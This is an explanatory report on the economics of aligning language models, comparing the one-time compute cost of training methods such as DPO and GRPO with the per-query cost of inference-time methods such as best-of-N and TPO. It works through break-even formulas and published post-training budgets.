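# Paying once or paying per query: the cost of training alignment into a model versus adding it at inference

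## Two ways to pay for aligned behavior

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these models into assistants that answer the public's questions, and they want the assistants to stick to the question and decline to help with crimes, for example. Alignment is the work of making a model behave the way people want.

A developer can align a model during training or at inference, when the trained model is run to answer queries. Training-time alignment changes the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model behaves well without extra computation per answer. Inference-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and uses extra computation on each query to get a better-behaved answer. The developer pays for the training once but pays for the extra inference on every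 query.

### How a model writes an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. A model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The model that writes the answers is called the policy model. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here each action is a token.

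Suppose a user writes that she takes warfarin and asks whether she can have ibuprofen for a headache. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take it, so a careful answer would advise against the combination and refer her to a pharmacist or doctor. A model fresh from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from the internet, may instead continue with more questions, as if completing a page from a health forum. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the effect with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, a gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

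### Training the behavior in

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of further training. People, or a stronger model, write good answers to many prompts, and the developer trains the policy model to predict those answers token by token, just as it learned to predict internet text. If enough of the examples answer medical questions carefully, the model will tend to warn the warfarin user, even if none of them mentions warfarin.

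Preference training relies on comparisons instead. An annotator sees two answers to the warfarin question, a yes and a warning, and marks the warning as better. Developers use such pairs in two main ways.

In reinforcement learning from a reward model, the developer first trains the reward model: a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. The usual training method ties the gap between two scores to the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

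P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of 2 points, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 88%. The policy model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. The score only approximates what people want, so too much training against it makes the policy's answers worse even as their scores rise, which researchers call over-optimization.

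Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the same pairs to make the warning more probable relative to the plain yes, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference point. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) points out that DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and so avoids the compute-intensive step of generating new answers with the policy during training.

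### Buying the behavior with each query

The standard inference-time method is best-of-N. The policy model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. If the policy model writes four answers to the warfarin user's question and only one contains the warning, she sees the warning only if the reward model scores that answer highest.

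Suppose each draft has a 40% chance of including the warning. If the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of four includes it is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. Real drafts are rarely that independent. Xiao and Zhu note that a language model's candidates often differ in wording but mean much the same thing. If all four drafts omit the warning, choosing among them doesn't help.

Guided decoding acts earlier, while the policy model is still writing. At each step, the policy produces probabilities for the next token. A scorer, which may be a reward model or a smaller classifier, rates the leading candidates by how good an answer each is likely to lead to, and the system adjusts the probabilities to favor the better-rated ones before picking a token. For the warfarin question, a low score for "Yes" as the first token might keep the policy from writing the unsafe sentence. The drawback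 is that the scorer may have to run hundreds of times for one answer.

Neither method changes the policy model. Lambert makes this point about best-of-N and adds that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, which use extra computation to answer a subscriber's query. Because the model is unchanged, the system has to write and score all its drafts again when the next user asks about warfarin and ibuprofen. A developer could instead fine-tune the policy on the winning drafts, which is one form of distillation, but that would be a way of training the model.

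### Counting the operations

Comparing the two kinds of spending takes a common unit. The one used here is the PFLOP, 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and two rules of thumb cover most of what a developer needs to count:

- Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token.
- Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter per token.

The 2 comes from the two operations a neural network performs with each weight for each token. It multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, counted operations this way. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) uses the same figure for inference and applies it to every token in both the prompt and the answer.

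Training starts with the same forward pass, then adds a backward pass to compute how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because, for each layer, it must compute how the error depends on both the layer's weights and its inputs. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* accordingly counts 2 operations for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, for a total of 6.

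*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the 6-operation rule to supervised fine-tuning and combines it with the 2-operation rule to estimate the compute for reinforcement learning. The policy generates an answer (2), a frozen reference copy processes it (2), and the policy trains on it (6), for a total of 10 operations per parameter for each token of the answer, excluding scoring. Reward models also follow the 2-operation rule. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds a term for the layer that produces the score, but that layer runs once per answer and does a few thousand operations, compared with billions per token in the rest of the model.

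The estimate can be off for two reasons. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and their count should include only the active parameters. The rules also leave out attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The GPT-3 paper ignored attention because it typically took less than 10% of the computation in the models it covered, but the share grows with the length of the text. A common design for a 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and internal vectors of 8,192 numbers. With 500 tokens of preceding text, attention in such a model adds about 1.3 billion operations to the 140 billion that the rule gives for each token, or roughly 1%, so the rule is good enough for ordinary questions and answers. With 50,000 tokens, attention adds about 130 billion operations and nearly doubles the total.

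### A running example

Let the policy model have 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and let the reward model have 8 billion. A typical query has a 500-token prompt, which leaves room for the developer's standing instructions as well as the user's question, and gets a 500-token answer. One ordinary answer, with no selection or steering, then costs

2 × 70 billion × 1,000 tokens = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about 0.14 PFLOP.

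Training the same model once on an example of the same length takes three times as much computation, 0.42 PFLOP, so one training example takes about as much as answering three user queries.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Reading the prompt and writing the answer each take 0.07 of the 0.14 PFLOP. But the two steps take different amounts of time on a chip, and developers pay for chips by the hour.

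When a query arrives, the chip can process all 500 tokens of the prompt in parallel because they are already available. But the model cannot compute each token of the answer until it has computed the one before. As JAX's *All About Transformer Inference* explains, each new token usually takes a separate pass through the whole model. A key-value cache stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so the system doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. In the running example, generating the 500-token answer would mean processing about 375,000 tokens without the cache, compared with 1,000 with it.

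The passes still use the hardware inefficiently. Xiao and Zhu describe prompt reading as compute-bound, or limited by the speed of arithmetic, and answer writing as memory-bound, meaning that the chip spends much of its time fetching data. They attribute this to the constant reading of the key-value cache, but the hardware must also fetch all the model's weights for every pass. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fill 140 gigabytes. One fetch serves 500 tokens when the system reads a prompt, but only one when it writes an answer for a single user. Operators reduce this gap by generating many users' answers together, so that they share each fetch, but this usually doesn't close it.

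Engineers call the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves its utilization. If a chip reached 40% utilization on the prompt and 10% on the answer (made-up figures), the answer would take four times as long for the same number of operations. It would also use four times as many GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one hour's use of one accelerator chip.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO work on finished texts, which the chip can process in parallel, much as it does a prompt. Best-of-N requires the policy model to generate more answers, which uses the hardware inefficiently. A comparison in PFLOPs alone will therefore tend to understate the hardware time best-of-N needs relative to supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Reinforcement learning falls in between, since the policy has to generate answers before it can train on them.

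### Once, or on every query

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the general point that training a stronger model improves every future query at a large up-front cost, while extra computation at inference improves only the query at hand. An advantage of the second approach is that operators can choose which queries get the extra computation. A system could run best-of-N on questions about drug interactions and generate a single answer to everything else. Zhao also observes that even an expensive training run can be cheap per query if the model will answer billions of them, whereas for a small number of very valuable queries it may make sense to spend heavily on each.

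For any particular behavior, the choice between training and inference depends on a fixed cost and an extra cost per query. The fixed cost is everything the developer pays once to train the behavior in, including data, staff, failed runs, testing and computation. The extra cost per query is the cost of the computation that an inference-time method adds to the 0.14 PFLOP of an ordinary answer. This extra cost adds up with each query, and the break-even volume is the number of queries at which its total equals the fixed cost. Training costs less if the model will answer more than that many queries before a newer version replaces it.

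## The break-even calculation

Suppose it costs F to train a behavior into a model. Each query then costs c_trained with the trained model, or c_inference with the original model and an inference-time method. After Q queries, the developer has spent

training: F + c_trained × Q

inference: c_inference × Q

Setting the two totals equal and solving for the break-even volume, Q*, gives

Q* = F / (c_inference − c_trained)

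The trained model still uses compute to answer each query, so the formula divides by the difference in compute per query between the two methods. In the running example, c_trained is the 0.14 PFLOP of an ordinary answer. If training took 50,000 PFLOP and an inference-time method used 0.64 PFLOP per query (both invented figures), the break-even volume would be 50,000 / (0.64 − 0.14), or 100,000 queries. Doubling the training compute or halving the extra compute per query would double that number.

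The formula relies on four assumptions:

- Both options give equally good answers.
- Costs stay constant. Every query costs the same, and prices don't change while the model is in use.
- The developer knows how many queries the model will get.
- The calculation includes only costs that differ between the options. Both need the same pretrained model, for example, so the cost of pretraining drops out. If the inference-time method needs a reward model that the developer would not otherwise build, the cost of building it comes off F.

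### Test-Time Preference Optimization

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, compared the computation for a training run with that for an inference-time method on a 70-billion-parameter model. Their method, TPO, adds written criticism to best-of-N. With the settings they used for benchmarks, each query goes through these steps:

1. The policy model writes five answers, and a reward model scores them.
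2. The policy model reads the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and writes a critique explaining why one is better.
3. It turns the critique into suggestions for improvement.
4. It writes five new answers that follow the suggestions, and the reward model scores those too.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 with the best and worst answers so far, then returns the highest-scoring answer of all.

For the warfarin question, the best first draft might warn against ibuprofen and the worst might say it is fine. The critique would point out the missing warning, and the suggestions might include listing signs of bleeding to watch for. By the end, the policy model has written 15 answers, two critiques and two sets of suggestions.

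For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the same starting model with DPO, using the same reward model to choose the better and worse answers in each pair. Using an open-source calculator, they estimated that training on 64,000 instances of up to 2,048 tokens took about 72,840 PFLOP, while TPO, with a maximum context of 4,096 tokens, took about 9.3 PFLOP "per query". They describe this as less than 0.01% of the training computation, but it is 0.013%. Their poster at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, corrects the percentage but omits "per query", so the two figures look like totals for the same job.

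The percentage is right for one query. But the 9.3 PFLOP recurs with every query, while the 72,840 PFLOP does not. Dividing one by the other gives 7,832 queries. Subtracting the 0.14 PFLOP that the DPO model needs for an ordinary answer raises the break-even volume slightly:

72,840 / (9.3 − 0.14) ≈ 7,950 queries

| Queries answered | DPO, total PFLOP | TPO, total PFLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72,840 | 9.3 |
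| 1,000 | 72,980 | 9,300 |
| 8,000 | 73,960 | 74,400 |
| 100,000 | 86,840 | 930,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 212,840 | 9,300,000 |

At a million queries, TPO has used about 44 times as much computation as DPO. A service that gets one query per second would reach the break-even volume in a little over two hours.

Li and colleagues add that companies usually train released models on much larger preference sets, which increases TPO's relative advantage. A larger training run increases F in the formula, so ten times as much training would move the break-even volume to about 80,000 queries. TPO would still cost more beyond that volume.

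Both of the original figures are rough. The training figure works out at 1.14 PFLOP per instance, or about 8 operations per parameter for each of 2,048 tokens. This is consistent with 6 operations to train the policy and 2 to run DPO's frozen reference copy. But each DPO instance contains two answers, and if each filled 2,048 tokens, the total would be about twice as high. Many instances will be shorter than the maximum, which would lower the total.

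The 72,840 PFLOP also covers only the training run. To make the preference pairs, the team had the model write five answers to each prompt and scored them all. At the lengths used in the running example, this step would add roughly 32,000 PFLOP and raise the break-even volume to about 11,400 queries. Staff time, failed runs and testing would raise it further.

TPO's estimated 9.3 PFLOP is enough to process about 66,000 tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model, or 16 full contexts of 4,096 tokens. TPO's loop calls the policy model 19 times if each answer counts as one call, so the estimate assumes long texts. Shorter texts would reduce the compute for both methods, so the break-even volume should change less than either method's compute.

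### HyperAlign

*HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) compared the time spent once on training an image generator with the time added to each image. The generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over several dozen steps. Two existing inference-time methods, FreeDoM and DyMO, steer the unfinished picture toward a higher reward score. They compute how changes to the picture would affect the score, which makes each image slow to produce.

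HyperAlign trains a second network to steer the image model. The network takes the prompt and the unfinished picture as input and produces a small adjustment to the image model's weights. Xie and colleagues call this test-time alignment because the adjustment differs from prompt to prompt. But most of the cost comes from training the second network once, so the break-even calculation should count HyperAlign as a training method.

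They write the total time as

T_all = T_train + T_test × P

where P is the number of prompts. For 1,000 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and fairly small image model, they report 8.83 hours for HyperAlign, including 8 hours of training. They give 66 hours for FreeDoM and 83 for DyMO. These totals imply about 3 seconds per image for HyperAlign, 238 for FreeDoM and 299 for DyMO. The 8 hours of training would then pay for themselves after about 123 images against FreeDoM and 97 against DyMO.

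However, the 66 and 83 hours seem to come from the wrong model. They match the 240 and 300 seconds per image that Xie and colleagues report for FLUX, a slower image model. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they report 120 and 162 seconds, which would make the totals about 33 and 45 hours. Matching each method's time to the right model gives higher break-even volumes:

| Image model | HyperAlign training | HyperAlign, per image | Compared with | Other method, per image | Break-even |
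|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 hours | 3 s | FreeDoM | 120 s | 246 images |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 hours | 3 s | DyMO | 162 s | 181 images |
| FLUX | 12 hours | 16 s | FreeDoM | 240 s | 193 images |
| FLUX | 12 hours | 16 s | DyMO | 300 s | 152 images |

Elsewhere in the paper, Xie and colleagues equate the 8 hours of training with the time it takes to generate 240 images with FreeDoM or 178 with DyMO. Those figures use the correct times but don't subtract the 3 seconds HyperAlign itself takes per image. All of these calculations add GPU-hours of training to seconds of waiting, which works only if each image is generated on a single GPU.

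The 3-second version is the fastest of three, and its quality may not match DyMO's. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it beat FreeDoM on all five automatic quality scores but beat DyMO on only two. The most thorough version takes 5 seconds and beat DyMO on four of the five. Using it would raise the break-even volume against DyMO only from 181 images to 183.

The break-even point depends far more on the size of the training run. Xie and colleagues put the training compute for DanceGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for image models, at 216 GPU-hours. If that figure applies to Stable Diffusion 1.5, where DanceGRPO also takes 3 seconds per image, it would break even with DyMO after about 4,900 images.

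### Other uses of the formula

Several recent papers apply the same calculation to quite different choices. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, use it to decide between a small model with a lot of training and a large model with less. If the two are equally good, the small one costs more to train but less to run. The break-even volume, in tokens instead of queries, is the extra training cost divided by the saving on each output token. Zhao and Ren point out that there is no break-even volume if one model costs less both to train and to run, because that model is the better choice at any volume.

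Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026), in *FLOP-Efficient Training*, start from the opposite end: they stop training early and make up the lost accuracy by sampling more answers. The break-even volume then becomes a limit on how much the model can be used before the extra sampling cancels the saving. If r is the share of the original training computation that remains and λ is how many times more each query costs, their limit is

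inference tokens ≤ 6(1 − r) / (λ − 1) × training tokens

If a model due to train on 3 trillion tokens is trained on only 40% of them, and each query then takes 8 times as much computation, the break-even point is 1.54 trillion inference tokens, or about 1.5 billion answers of 1,024 tokens. The 6 in the formula assumes that a training token takes 6 times as much computation as an inference token. The usual estimate is 6 operations per parameter for a training token and 2 for an inference token, a ratio of 3, which halves the break-even point to about 750 million answers.

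Their accuracy comparison also favors sampling, because they count a problem as solved if any sampled answer is correct. A user who gets one answer would benefit as much only if the system could always pick out the correct one.

A one-time saving can also lead to a higher cost per query when developers search for a better prompt. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) covers using a cheap model for the search, which may produce a longer prompt that the developer then pays for on every query. In this case, the break-even volume is the number of queries at which the total added cost of the longer prompt equals the saving. The calculation uses logged token counts from real calls because the instruction found by the search is only part of the text the developer pays to process.

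In other cases, the main fixed cost is labeling data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares fine-tuning a small model to run locally with buying decisions from a commercial service. Training on 4,000 labeled examples takes only 17 seconds on one GPU, so the break-even volume is roughly the cost of the labels divided by the service's price per decision. If, for illustration, each label cost 10 cents and each decision cost a tenth of a cent, the labels would cost $400 and pay for themselves after 400,000 decisions. The actual break-even volume would be higher, because running the local model also costs money.

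*Inference-Time Distillation* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cost per task without training a model. An expensive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completes a few hundred tasks, and its work then serves as examples for a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini. The cheaper model handles later tasks, but the expensive one takes over any step where the cheaper model's attempts disagree. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of planning tasks, collecting 500 examples cost $29.50. The cost per task fell from $0.059 to $0.024, so the examples paid for themselves after 843 tasks.

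That calculation treats the 500 tasks as extra work. If they were part of the job anyway, the developer would have paid for the expensive model to do them under either option. Their cost would then not affect the comparison, and the developer would start saving money with the first task the cheaper model took over.

*Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) applies the formula to a controller that decides how much computation each query gets. The paper divides the tokens used to fit the controller by the tokens saved per query, and notes that the break-even point changes with the configuration and the speed of the system.

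### When quality differs

If one option gives better answers, the developer can compare what each option costs per acceptable answer. For problems with a correct solution, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the cost of one attempt divided by the probability of success. A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so a correct answer costs 2 cents. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

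Let s be the share of answers that are acceptable under each option. The number of acceptable answers at which the options cost the same is

A* = F / (c_inference / s_inference − c_trained / s_trained)

Using the same reward model, TPO beat the DPO model on every reported benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, TPO won 69.7% of the time and the DPO model 50.4%. If a win counts as an acceptable answer, the break-even point is about 5,600 acceptable answers, which would take TPO about 8,000 queries. That is almost the same as before because, although the DPO model fails more often, each extra attempt takes only 0.14 PFLOP.

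Dividing the cost per query by the success rate assumes that someone notices a bad answer and asks again. A student may see that a proof doesn't work, but a warfarin user who is wrongly told that ibuprofen is fine has no reason to ask again. The calculation counts a bad answer only as a wasted query, when for alignment the harm it does may matter more.

*EcoAlign* (2025), which covers models that take both images and text, argues for measuring the expected cost of each safe and useful outcome instead of raw computation. In its tests, a single ordinary answer had a safety score of 55.2. Best-of-5 cost 5.6 times as much and scored 58.8, while EcoAlign's own method cost 31.9 times as much and scored 91.8. If these scores were the percentage of answers that are safe, each safe answer would cost 1.8 times as much as one ordinary answer for the ordinary model, 9.5 times as much for best-of-5 and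 34.7 times as much for EcoAlign. The ordinary model looks cheapest by this measure, even though almost half its answers would be unsafe.

To correct for this, the developer can put a price h on each unacceptable answer, in the same unit as the other costs. The formula for the break-even volume becomes

Q* = F / [(c_inference − c_trained) − h × (s_inference − s_trained)]

With the TPO figures, adding 20 PFLOP for each unacceptable answer raises the break-even volume from about 8,000 to 13,700 queries. Above about 47 PFLOP, the compute used for some 340 ordinary answers, the denominator is negative and DPO never breaks even. If the trained model gives the better answers, the adjustment lowers the break-even volume.

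A small gain in quality may not be worth much extra computation, though. Erol and colleagues tested two common inference-time methods on tasks including arithmetic, science questions and competition mathematics. One was majority voting, which samples several answers and returns the most common, and the other had the model revise its own work. They found the gains rarely justified the cost. These tasks mostly test whether an answer is correct, so the result may not carry over to safety, where a single failure can be expensive.

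### When demand is uncertain

A developer usually has to choose before knowing how many queries will come. Zhao and Ren separate two questions here: how much training is expected to save, and how likely it is to save anything. In this report's terms, the expected saving is

(c_inference − c_trained) × average demand − F

while the chance of a saving is the probability that demand exceeds Q*. The first depends only on average demand, as long as the cost per query is fixed. The second depends on the whole range of possible demand.

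Suppose a developer is choosing between DPO and TPO for a new product, and treats them as equally good. There is an 80% chance that the product will flop and get 2,000 queries, and a 20% chance that it will get 100,000. Average demand is 21,600 queries, so DPO would save about 125,000 PFLOP on average. But there is only a 20% chance that it will save anything. If the product flops, DPO will use about 54,500 PFLOP more than TPO would have.

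The two measures can also disagree the other way. With an 80% chance of 9,000 queries and a 20% chance of none, training will probably save a little compute. But average demand is 7,200 queries, below the break-even volume, so the expected result is a loss of about 6,900 PFLOP. A company with many products can reasonably go by the expected saving, since its gains and losses will tend to average out. A small company that can't absorb the loss may care more about the probability of saving.

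Average demand is also not enough if the cost per query changes with traffic, for example because a busy service uses its chips more efficiently than a quiet one. The developer then has to work out the cost at each level of demand and average the results.

Some developers can launch with an inference-time method and train the model only once the accumulated extra inference cost equals F. If demand stops before that point, they have made the cheaper choice. If it continues, they pay F twice, once in extra inference and once in training, instead of paying it once to train at the start. So apart from the cost of the ordinary answers, which they would pay either way, they never spend more than twice what they would have spent with perfect foresight.

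## What it costs to train a behavior in

The fixed cost of training a behavior in includes much more than computation, which was 72,840 PFLOP for TPO's DPO baseline. Computation is the easiest part to calculate and often one of the smallest.

### Computation by training method

Suppose the developer in the running example trains the 70-billion-parameter model on 64,000 prompts, with 500 tokens in each prompt and 500 in each answer.

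Supervised fine-tuning uses one answer per prompt. At 0.42 PFLOP per example, the whole set takes about 26,900.

DPO uses two answers per prompt, so the policy trains on 2,000 tokens instead of 1,000. The frozen reference copy also processes both answers, bringing the total to 8 operations per parameter per token. This comes to 1.12 PFLOP per pair and about 71,700 PFLOP for the set, close to the figure for TPO's DPO baseline.

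In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the answers itself. Generating an answer, running the reference copy and training on the result take about 0.70 PFLOP, and scoring with the 8-billion-parameter reward model adds 0.016 PFLOP. But the policy usually generates several answers to each prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, compares each answer's score with the average for that prompt, then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. With eight answers per prompt, training on the full set of prompts takes about 367,000 PFLOP, or five times as much as DPO.

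Reinforcement learning may not need that many prompts, though. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, used only 2,000, with eight answers to each. They first briefly fine-tuned Alibaba's pretrained Qwen3-14B-Base on 2,500 examples. Ordinary GRPO then raised the model's win rate from 7% to 37% on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. In the running example, 2,000 prompts would take about 11,500 PFLOP, less than half the total for supervised fine-tuning on the full set.

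### Why reinforcement learning is mostly inference

Writing the answers accounts for about a fifth of the operations in reinforcement learning, but it takes most of the time. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReDiPPO*, timed each step of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on two 4-billion-parameter models. For the first model, writing answers took 1,032 of 1,451 seconds on average, or 71%. For the second, which reasons at length before answering, it took 75% of the time.

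DAPO as Zhang and colleagues ran it takes about 10 operations per parameter per token: 2 to write the answer, 2 to recompute the probabilities of its tokens and 6 to train. If writing accounts for 2 of the 10 operations but 71% of the time, the chips do arithmetic about ten times as slowly while writing as during the rest of the work. The true gap was probably smaller, because the researchers discarded any prompt whose eight answers were all right or all wrong, and the models therefore wrote more answers than they trained on.

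These models were learning mathematics, and a simple rule checked their final answers. Preference training usually involves shorter answers and needs a reward model to score them, so the split may differ, but it will still involve generating a lot of text.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, adds a critic, a second network that estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out. It made training 27% slower for the first model and 21% slower for the second. Developers discard the critic after training, so it adds to the fixed cost but not to the cost per query.

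### From operations to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert computation to money with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator chip, has a peak speed of 0.989 PFLOP per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilization, it does about 1,424 PFLOP in an hour. TPO's DPO baseline would therefore take about 51 GPU-hours, or $120 at $2.35 an hour.

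Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for supervised fine-tuning, mostly between 15% and 35%, and prices between $1.50 and $3.00. If DPO behaves similarly, the run would cost $88 to $409. They assume even lower utilization for reinforcement learning because so much of it is inference, but their range is 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The table uses 10%, which falls in both ranges.

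| Method | Answers per prompt | PFLOP for 64,000 prompts | Utilization | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 26,900 | 40% | 19 | $44 |
| DPO | 2 | 71,700 | 40% | 50 | $118 |
| GRPO | 8 | 367,000 | 10% | 1,030 | $2,420 |

At 1% utilization, the GRPO run would cost about $24,000. The DPO row leaves out the step that produces the preference pairs, which needs 32,000 PFLOP. Writing the answers makes up about 22,400 of that and takes 63 GPU-hours at 10% utilization, more than the DPO training.

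### What low-rank adapters save

A developer can spend less on computing by training a low-rank adapter instead of the whole model. The original weights stay frozen. For each large weight matrix W, the developer trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67 million weights. At rank 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so the adapter has about 1 million weights, or 1.6% as many.

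Training an adapter instead of the whole model mainly saves memory. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, or at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes each. With an adapter, the frozen weights take 140 gigabytes and the trainable part roughly 20, so three chips might be enough. Hu and colleagues used rank-64 adapters to update their 14-billion-parameter policy on a single H200, which has 141 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning would have needed about 224 gigabytes.

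Adapters save less computation than memory. The backward pass no longer computes gradients for the frozen weights, but it still carries the error back through every layer. This cuts training from 6 operations per parameter per token to a little over 4. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate answers, and adapters don't reduce that work. If everything other than generation takes 29% of the run time, and training accounts for 6 of the 8 operations per parameter per token in that share, an adapter shortens the run by only about 7%.

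After training an adapter, the developer can add its weight update, BA, to the original weights once, so the adapter need not make queries more expensive. Data, testing and staff cost the same either way.

### Experiments and failed runs

Lambert estimates that developing a recipe for post-training (everything a developer does to a model after pretraining) can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs. Developing the final Tülu 3 model took on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-parameter models. At Lambert's ratio, the $120 DPO run would need $1,200 to $12,000 of earlier work.

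Even a known recipe takes several training runs. For a new base model, Lambert recommends trying ten learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, then trying more within the best range. He also suggests repeating the best settings with different random seeds, since one run can turn out better than another by chance.

For a small project in *InSPO*, Li, Lan and Qi (2025) trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with three passes over 60,000 preference pairs. Each run took 8 to 12 hours on four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, or 32 to 48 GPU-hours. InSPO trains 18% to 25% more slowly than plain DPO, so a plain DPO run might take less time. They also searched over nine combinations of settings for SimPO, another variant of DPO. If each combination got a full run, the search would take 288 to 432 GPU-hours and cost $680 to $1,020 even at the H100 price.

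Company accounts also suggest that final training runs are a small part of the total cost. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%, with wide margins of error. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other work. These shares include pretraining, so they are only a loose guide to alignment work, but they imply total spending of 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs.

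### Published post-training budgets

Olmo 3, a family of open models, has one of the most detailed public accounts. Lambert quotes its figures for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Pricing every GPU-hour at $2.35 gives:

| Stage | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4 learning rates, 256 chips each, 36 hours | 36,864 | $86,600 |
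| DPO | 64 chips per job, 18 hours | 1,152 per job | $2,700 per job |
| Extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 | 224 chips, 21 days | 112,896 | $265,300 |

The figure in the first row would have been a quarter as large with a single learning rate. The table leaves out about 12 hours of evaluation and merging after supervised fine-tuning and about five days of initial reinforcement learning. The team lost at least one of those five days to stability problems.

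Only part of this money went to alignment. Lambert describes supervised fine-tuning as teaching format and basic instruction-following, and preference training as teaching style and subtler human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind used for Olmo 3.1, improves performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. By this description, DPO, the preference-training stage, is the closest to alignment, and it is by far the cheapest stage in the table.

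The stages overlap, however, so the cost of a preference-training run can't be divided exactly between alignment and capability. Lambert notes that preference training also makes models slightly more capable, and the Olmo team chose a final version with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over versions that did best on chat tests.

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is easier to classify because its main purpose was to make GPT-3 follow instructions. OpenAI reported that the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of supervised fine-tuning (about 0.4 million PFLOP) and 60 of reinforcement learning (about 5.2 million PFLOP). Pretraining GPT-3 had taken about 314 million PFLOP. On H100s at 10% utilization, the reinforcement learning would cost about $34,000 today.

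DeepSeek's figures show how much the cost of training depends on its purpose. In 2024, the Chinese company reported that post-training its V3 model took 5,000 GPU-hours, which it valued at $10,000, excluding earlier research and experiments. For R1, a reasoning model built on V3's pretrained base, it reported 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000.

The largest companies disclose less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much computation in pretraining as in post-training. Its illustrative figures for GPT-4.5 are $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Since late 2024, companies have greatly expanded post-training, mainly to improve reasoning. Treating a recent post-training budget as the cost of alignment would therefore probably overestimate F.

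### Data, testing and staff

According to Lambert, training a language model takes millions of dollars' worth of data and computation, and often a technical team of tens to hundreds of people. Training in a single behavior takes much less, but the computation can still be small compared with the other costs.

If people labeled the 64,000 pairs at a hypothetical $1 each, the labels would cost $64,000, more than 500 times as much as the DPO run. Using an existing reward model instead to score five answers per prompt would take about 5,100 PFLOP, or $8 at 40% utilization. Many projects avoid the expense. Hu and colleagues and the InSPO team both drew their prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with AI-generated ratings.

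Testing requires many answers because failures may be rare. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 3,000 independent test prompts, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe answers on similar prompts is below 1 in 1,000. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts with no unsafe answers. Generating the answers costs little, but a person may have to read them.

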